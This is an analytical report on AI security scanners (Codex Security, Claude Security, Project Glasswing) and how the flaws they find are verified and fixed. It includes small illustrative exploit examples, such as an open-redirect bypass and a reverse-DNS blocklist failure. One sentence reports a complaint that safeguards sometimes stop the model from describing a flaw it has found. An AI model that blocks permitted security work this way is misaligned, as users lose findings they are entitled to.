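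The two products work in similar ways. Codex Security drafts a threat model that users can edit, examines the repository's history and new commits, and proposes patches for people to review. OpenAI's *FAQ* explains how Codex Security checks a finding more specifically than Anthropic does for its own product. The system tries to reproduce the flaw in an isolated container and saves the commands, test results and error messages as evidence. It marks the finding as validated if it reproduces the flaw. Otherwise the finding stays in the results without that mark, and an engineer can see what the system tried. A first scan may take several hours, or several days for a large repository.

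it-daily wrote that Codex Security aims to replace traditional SAST tools. OpenAI answers the question "Does it replace SAST?" with "No", because the older tools "still provide broad deterministic coverage". It does not, however, use their results as a starting point. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) explains that the hardest vulnerabilities usually come from a security check that exists but doesn't do its job. Its example is a web address that a program checks before decoding it. In Python, that might look like this:

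```python
url = request.json["redirect_url"]
if not re.match(r"^/[^/]", url):
    abort(400)
return redirect(unquote(url))
```

The check accepts only addresses that begin with a single slash, which normally lead to another page of the same site. An attacker can send `/%2Fevil.example`, which passes because its second character is a percent sign. Decoding then turns `%2F` into a slash, and browsers treat the resulting `//evil.example` as the address of a different site. A victim who follows a link to a site they trust ends up on the attacker's site. OpenAI cites a related flaw in Express, a widely used web framework, that became public in 2024.

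A taint rule that lists the check as a sanitizer stops tracking the address there and reports nothing. If the rule doesn't list the check, it reports the flaw but also flags the correct program, which decodes the address before checking it. A rule writer could get both cases right by marking decoded text as untrusted again, but only if they had thought of the problem. According to OpenAI, Codex Security instead tries to find an input that gets past the check. It may extract the relevant lines and run them on many generated inputs, or use a solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions.

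The WordPress study gives reason to doubt that models are good at this. All six models, including OpenAI's Codex, missed a flaw of the same type in Responsive Lightbox every time. Running the suspicious lines would probably have revealed the flaw, but the system has to flag those lines first.

OpenAI gives three reasons for not handing its agent a list of SAST findings. The agent might spend too much time where the scanner had already looked. It might adopt the scanner's assumptions about which checks are sufficient, and merely confirm or dismiss each report. OpenAI would also find it harder to tell which discoveries were the agent's own.

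The last reason concerns OpenAI's ability to measure its product and is not a reason for customers to keep the two separate. Li and colleagues' test gives some support to the first. IRIS, whose model reviews paths that CodeQL has found, detected far fewer Java flaws than Claude Code, which could search freely. But IRIS also restricts its model in other ways, and the two tools used different models, so starting from CodeQL's paths may explain only part of the gap.

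At the end of July, OpenAI published a command-line version of the scanner under an open-source licence, according to Vaughan's *Codex Security CLI* (2026). It can run before each commit and block changes if it finds flaws at or above a chosen severity. dsebastien criticises the tool, saying that its cost limit doesn't hold, that failed scans have to restart from the beginning, and that safeguards sometimes stop the model from describing a flaw it has found.

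### Dividing the work between rules and models

The established scanner companies also added AI models. Snyk integrated Claude in May, and Semgrep combined its rules with model reasoning. GitHub, which maintains CodeQL, now offers reviews by the AI assistant Copilot and scans of whole repositories alongside the security checks on pull requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*).

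Veracode's static analyser finds flaws by rule, and Veracode Fix then generates repairs from the company's database of earlier fixes. Veracode says this covers more than 70% of detected flaws in ten languages. It also says the product cuts average fix time "by 200%", which is impossible because a 100% cut would bring the time to zero.

Veracode's fixes start from the findings of a rule-based scanner, so the rule that found a flaw can also check the repair. Veracode argues that its fixes are more reliable because these findings are confirmed, so that "every suggested patch addresses a real vulnerability". Using rules doesn't guarantee this, because a rule-based scanner reports the same false positive every time, and a fix for a false positive changes code that had no flaw.

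Anthropic uses written patterns as well. In May it released a security-guidance plugin that reviews code as Claude writes it. The Tech Outlook's *Claude Code Gets New Security Guidance Plugin to Identify and Fix Vulnerabilities* describes three stages. When Claude edits a file, the plugin runs a quick check for risky patterns, such as dangerous libraries that programmers often misuse. After each turn, it reviews all the changes for less obvious flaws. When the developer commits the changes, it reads the surrounding code to confirm its findings.

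By December the Claude Security plugin could also filter another scanner's findings by checking each one against the code. The user supplies the findings in SARIF, a standard file format for scan results. Xiong and Zhang found that this kind of filtering also discards some real flaws, and Anthropic warns that the plugin may do so too. The plugin lists rejected findings under a separate heading, and Anthropic asks users to read them themselves because the model is more likely to reject a real flaw if the scanner described it in only a few words. This avoids OpenAI's main concern, because the job is separate from a full scan and the scanner's list doesn't influence where that scan looks.

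The plugin and the Codex command-line tool both produce SARIF files too. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* that the results then appear on pull requests just as CodeQL's or Semgrep's do. A company can therefore run a model and its existing scanner on the same code for a few months and count the real flaws that only one of them reported. Forrester's prediction that bundled scanners would replace separate contracts depends on that number.

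### Veracode's objections in December

Soon after the February launch, Veracode's *Why Claude Code Security Isn't Replacing Application Security* listed what the tool was not designed to do. Several of those gaps have closed:

| What Veracode found missing | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Continuous scanning | Available in the hosted service since October |
| Automatic pull-request checks that can block a merge | Available through the plugin on GitHub.com |
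| Findings sorted by CWE, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses | Available in both versions |
| Threat modelling | Claude writes a draft and the team corrects it |
| Governance and policy across all applications | Partly available |
| Deterministic results | Still missing |
| Evidence for compliance audits | Partly available |
| Dependency management | Still missing |

Governance has improved within a project. Administrators decide who may view, triage or manage findings, each finding can have an owner, and its history records every change. But Veracode used "governance" to mean a policy that applies to everything a company runs. A Claude Security project holds at most eight repositories, so a company with 1,000 repositories would need at least 125 projects. The company could collect the findings through the new programming interface and build its own overview. In its July documentation,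 Anthropic still left policy enforcement to a customer's existing scanners.

The pull-request check also leaves gaps in a policy of scanning everything. With Anthropic's sample settings, a draft pull request passes unscanned until its author marks it as ready. Pull requests from Dependabot, GitHub's automatic service for updating third-party components, also pass unscanned, and Anthropic tells teams to review those themselves.

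Results still vary between scans, which Anthropic attributes to how the agents work. Better tracking now keeps a finding from disappearing when one scan misses it, but it can't help with a flaw that no scan has reported yet. Customers also can't keep the hosted scanner on an old model version to compare results over time, because they choose the model for a project's chat but not for its scans.

Compliance auditors now have more to examine. A plugin report comes with a record of the exact commit, the level of effort and how thoroughly the agents verified the findings. The hosted service shows when each finding appeared, how the team resolved it and any note explaining a dismissal. These records are reasonable evidence that a company looked for flaws and dealt with what it found, but weaker evidence that every release went through the same check, because Claude decides how closely to examine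 each change. Repeating a scan may also still produce a different list of findings, which was the vendors' original complaint.

Dependency management has changed least. Veracode wanted a constantly updated feed of known vulnerabilities, a record of which components depend on which others, a list of every component in a program and checks on their licences. Anthropic describes none of these functions and assigns supply-chain checks to other tools. Continuous scanning doesn't fill the gap, because new commits trigger it. When somebody publishes a flaw in a library, the customer's code hasn't changed, so Claude has nothing new to scan, whereas an SCA tool can report the problem that day.

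## How many flaws AI scanning has found since February, and how many were fixed

In February, Anthropic said that models find large numbers of real vulnerabilities, and Snyk replied that finding them had never been the hard part. Later figures can be used to test both claims. By December 2026 Anthropic had published several large totals, but they are counts of different things, and only one comes with a usable figure for how many flaws were fixed.

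| Total | What it counts | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500, February | High-severity flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found in open-source code | No separate figure |
| 5,087, up to 2 November | Flaws Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers | 629 |
| At least 129,000, April to July | Verified flaws found under Project Glasswing | Unknown |
| A million or more | Flaws that Claude Security users found, according to Anthropic | Unknown |
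| 493, October | Needlessly exposed code and conflicting settings in 25 open-source projects | Unknown, apart from changes in OpenSSH |

### What became of the 500

When Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, it was still sorting the 500 flaws and reporting them to maintainers. It doesn't appear to have published how many of them maintainers later accepted or patched. The three it described publicly have fixes. CGIF's developer fixed the overflow in version 0.5.1, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws in Open-Source Software*, and fixes for GhostScript and OpenSC were in the source code by 20 February.

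Anthropic's public dashboard of reported flaws starts with findings from 1 November 2025, so it probably includes some of the 500. But it combines the results of all Claude models, and outsiders can't pick out the February flaws. For example, an entry for OpenSC could easily be mistaken for the OpenSC flaw from February, but it concerns data copied into a 32-byte buffer, whereas the February flaw was a series of `strcat` calls on a 4,096-byte one.

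### Reported flaws and patches

The dashboard is the best record of what happens after a model finds a possible flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability the models produce, counted before anyone checks it. Six outside security firms then try to reproduce the candidates, rate their severity and write reports for the maintainers. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidates. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real.

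This is far above the 14% precision Semgrep measured for Claude Code in 2025, but the two figures aren't comparable. Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings, so the other 31,590 candidates may include a higher share of false positives. The 6,009 also include bugs that were already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Many of the findings are memory errors, which a crash can confirm. Still, outside reviewers have confirmed thousands of findings, which supports Anthropic's first claim.

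Some of them also fit Anthropic's February argument better than the 500 did. Most of the roughly 90 CVE records on the dashboard concern memory errors, but one describes a complete login bypass in Rocket.Chat, a messaging program. Another describes a flaw in Gitea, a code-hosting program, where a key meant for one repository could expose data from others. This is broken access control, the kind of flaw Anthropic had said its tool would find.

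Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, whose maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 (71%) and patched 629 (12%). An acknowledgement means only that the maintainer responded, so the share that maintainers confirmed is unknown. A security advisory is better evidence that somebody accepted a flaw. The findings had received 733 CVE records and GitHub advisories, so at most 14% of the reported flaws had either, although some maintainers publish a fix without an advisory. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without the outside review, and it warns that these may contain false positives.

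A lower count of fixes appeared in November, when Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck had found only 217 fixed vulnerabilities after seven months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the same number for entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings separate from the headline counts. Anthropic's glossary doesn't explain why the two differ. The fix rate is low by either measure, at 4% in the ledger and 12% in the headline count. Neither count includes repairs that companies in Project Glasswing made to their own software.

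The backlog is also growing. On 22 May, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 flaws. Over the next 164 days Anthropic's totals rose by 3,491 reports and 532 patches, or more than six new reports for every patch. At that pace, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years even if no new reports arrived. (The comparison is rough, because the May figures may cover only the Claude Mythos Preview model.)

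There is no reliable figure for how long repairs take. VulnCheck found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice in its first five months, each time in bulk, and that the disclosure date listed for a finding wasn't the day its details appeared. Individual cases vary too much to show a typical repair time. CGIF's patch came out the day Anthropic reported the flaw, but Anthropic had taken a month to report it.

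These numbers support Snyk's claim that repair is slow, but checking is also slow. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic calls human review the step that limits how fast flaws are disclosed. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (May 2026) says the bottleneck had moved to "verification, triage, and patching". Finding flaws had been a limit before that, at least in the software Anthropic scanned, because the models found so many that people had missed.

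An organisation that owns the code can assign its own staff to fix it. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The fix rate can't be calculated without the number of issues Anthropic found, and an "issue" may be less serious than a vulnerability.

Many of the unrepaired flaws may never matter to an attacker. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Garrity examined 300 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Project Glasswing and found that attackers had exploited two. One was a SQL injection in the publishing program Ghost, a type of flaw that rule-based scanners generally detect well. This low number is only mildly reassuring, because most of the flaws had been public for a few months at most.

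### Project Glasswing and Claude Security users

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview on important software before attackers had similar models. On 22 May, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In October it counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from the project between April and July, plus another 5,500 from its own open-source scanning up to October. It said that more than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical.

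The total comes from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but partners with many findings may have been more likely to answer. "Verified" may also mean something different at each company. Most partners examine their own code, so no independent maintainer confirms the result. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many of the 129,000 findings the partners fixed or how fast.

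In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security researcher Bruce Schneier objected to an earlier status report for similar reasons. He complained that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch and that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. Withholding details of unfixed flaws is normal practice. For each of its open-source findings, Anthropic publishes a hash in the ledger, which is a short code computed from the full report. When the report becomes public, anyone can recompute the code to check that Anthropic hasn't altered the text. This proves what Anthropic wrote, but not that the flaw is real, and it doesn't cover the partners' 129,000.

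Anthropic says that Claude Security users have found a million or more vulnerabilities. This is the largest total and the hardest to interpret, because the vulnerabilities are in private code that outsiders can't examine and the number depends heavily on how much code customers scan. For example, 10,000 repositories with 100 findings each would total a million. Without the share of findings that customers confirmed, the total is evidence of heavy use but only weak evidence of accuracy.

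### Disabled protections and exposed code

Most of the 493 issues from October are a different kind of problem. Chris Rohlf argues in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (2026) that fixing one vulnerability reveals nothing about the others, whereas making code unreachable protects against flaws nobody has found yet. So he and his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to look for code that outsiders could reach but didn't need, and for settings that weaken each other.

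Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, reports that the 25 projects had more than five million lines of code and over 17,000 configuration options, 3,842 of which affected a security control. All eleven projects meant to be used only after login had code that a visitor could reach without logging in. Anthropic said these findings were not immediately exploitable on their own, so Constantin's description of the 493 as "flaws" should be read with some caution.

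The conflicting settings were more serious. Claude found 162 security-related combinations that the software accepted without a warning, and in 94 of them one setting silently switched off a protection. In four unrelated projects, rules that blocked clients by name failed in the same way. This invented version shows the mistake:

```python
client = ip_address
if settings.reverse_dns:
    client = look_up_name(ip_address)
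if client in blocked_names:
    refuse()
```

If an administrator blocks `bad.example` but has switched off reverse DNS (which finds the name belonging to an address), the program compares the blocked name with the client's numeric address, such as `203.0.113.7`. The two never match, so the client gets in. Another project had a 21-year-old conflict between two settings. One required every client to present a certificate, and the other was meant only to delay that check, but using both removed the check and the server accepted anyone.

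OpenSSH, the standard program for secure remote login, had about 4,500 lines of experimental code for a signature method called ML-DSA-44. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* that outsiders could reach this code before logging in, even if the administrator had excluded the method. The server parsed a client's key before checking whether that type of key was allowed. Version 10.5, released on 11 August (OpenSSH, 2026), checks the type before parsing the key. The developers listed the change as a bug fix, not a security fix. Claude then found two remaining gaps, one of which let a client misstate the type of its key.

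The next version, 10.6, fixed a clearer fault that Rohlf had found with Claude. In an OpenSSH configuration file, `none` should switch certain options off:

```text
AuthorizedPrincipalsFile /etc/ssh/principals
Match User backup
    AuthorizedPrincipalsFile none
```

The last line should disable the file for the user `backup`, but the server looked for a file named `none`. OpenSSH (2026) listed this issue as a security fix in its notes for 6 October. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many of the other issues maintainers accepted or fixed.

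Rules could have caught some of these problems if somebody had supplied the right facts. A CodeQL query can check whether any path through OpenSSH reaches the key parser before the check on key types, once its author has named both functions. The same query would find nothing wrong with version 10.5, because a check now comes first, even if the client can give that check false information. For the blocked names, a rule would have to specify that `client` may hold an address while the list holds names, because an ordinary analyser treats both as text.

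The certificate conflict is harder to specify in advance because each setting works correctly alone. A team could test pairs of settings on a running server. An average of about 154 security-related options per project gives roughly 12,000 pairs, which a computer can test, but someone has to define the correct result for each. Once a conflict is known, a simple rule can block the combination whenever the server starts, which takes almost no computing power. All this is inferred from how the tools work, since nobody seems to have published results from running a SAST tool on the same versions.

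### Adding and comparing the totals

Adding these totals together would be wrong because they count different things, namely candidates, verified flaws, reports and risky settings. They may also overlap. A Glasswing partner that uses Claude Security could contribute the same flaw to two totals, and two partners could report the same flaw in a shared library. Even Anthropic's own list has contained duplicates. Three of its dashboard totals fell between October and November, mainly because many reported findings duplicated others on the list.

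Comparing these counts with a SAST tool's alerts is just as misleading. In the study by Li and colleagues, CodeQL produced 6,345 alerts on a single project, gpac, most of them false. At that rate, 21 projects would produce more alerts than Glasswing's 129,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's 37,966 unchecked candidates are a closer match for raw alerts, but both counts still depend on how much code each tool scanned and which rules or prompts it used. A fair comparison requires running both tools on the same versions of the code and checking their findings the same way.

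### A free scanner without human review

Anthropic was short of reviewers, so it left them out of OSS Scanner, the free service it opened to open-source maintainers on 8 October. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had been able to review only about 6,000.

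Maintainers have to request the service by submitting a pull request with a contact address, a link to the code and a file that builds the project, so that the model can test it without internet access, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects* (2026). They can add a threat model defining which code to test and what counts as a vulnerability, and can turn the reports off later. By 9 October the service's page had 116 pull requests, although Anthropic chooses which projects to accept.

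Because the reports may be wrong, Anthropic sets no deadline for publishing them. If a person later validates a flaw, the usual 90 days begin when the maintainer learns of the validation. The lack of a deadline removes some pressure, but maintainers are still responsible for verifying both the reports and the fixes, as Abdullahi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Launches Free AI Security Scans for Open Source*. This work is often unpaid, although a maintainer who knows the code may need less time than an outside firm.

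Maintainers have had mixed experiences with AI-written reports. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described volunteers flooded with reports that lacked detail and often identified no real error. Anthropic says quality has since risen, and points out that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But CyberGym uses known flaws, so these scores don't show how many of a model's other reports are false.

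OpenSSH's developers write that many of the AI reports they receive describe issues with no security impact under realistic conditions, but that they "very much welcome" the reports, especially those that come with human triage, test cases and a proposed fix. They have seen different researchers independently find a bug that an AI tool had already identified. Since attackers could presumably do the same, the team now releases fixes more often instead of saving them for the next planned version.

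By November they had become more worried. In *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released*, Hansteen (2026) quotes the developer Damien Miller as saying that AI agents had rediscovered bugs "sometimes within hours", and that long periods of secrecy therefore mainly help attackers. The OpenSSH team released version 10.6p2 one day after learning of a critical flaw affecting some Linux systems. Anthropic plans to shorten the disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws from 90 days to 30 in January 2027, which will add pressure on projects that already struggle to patch within 90 days.
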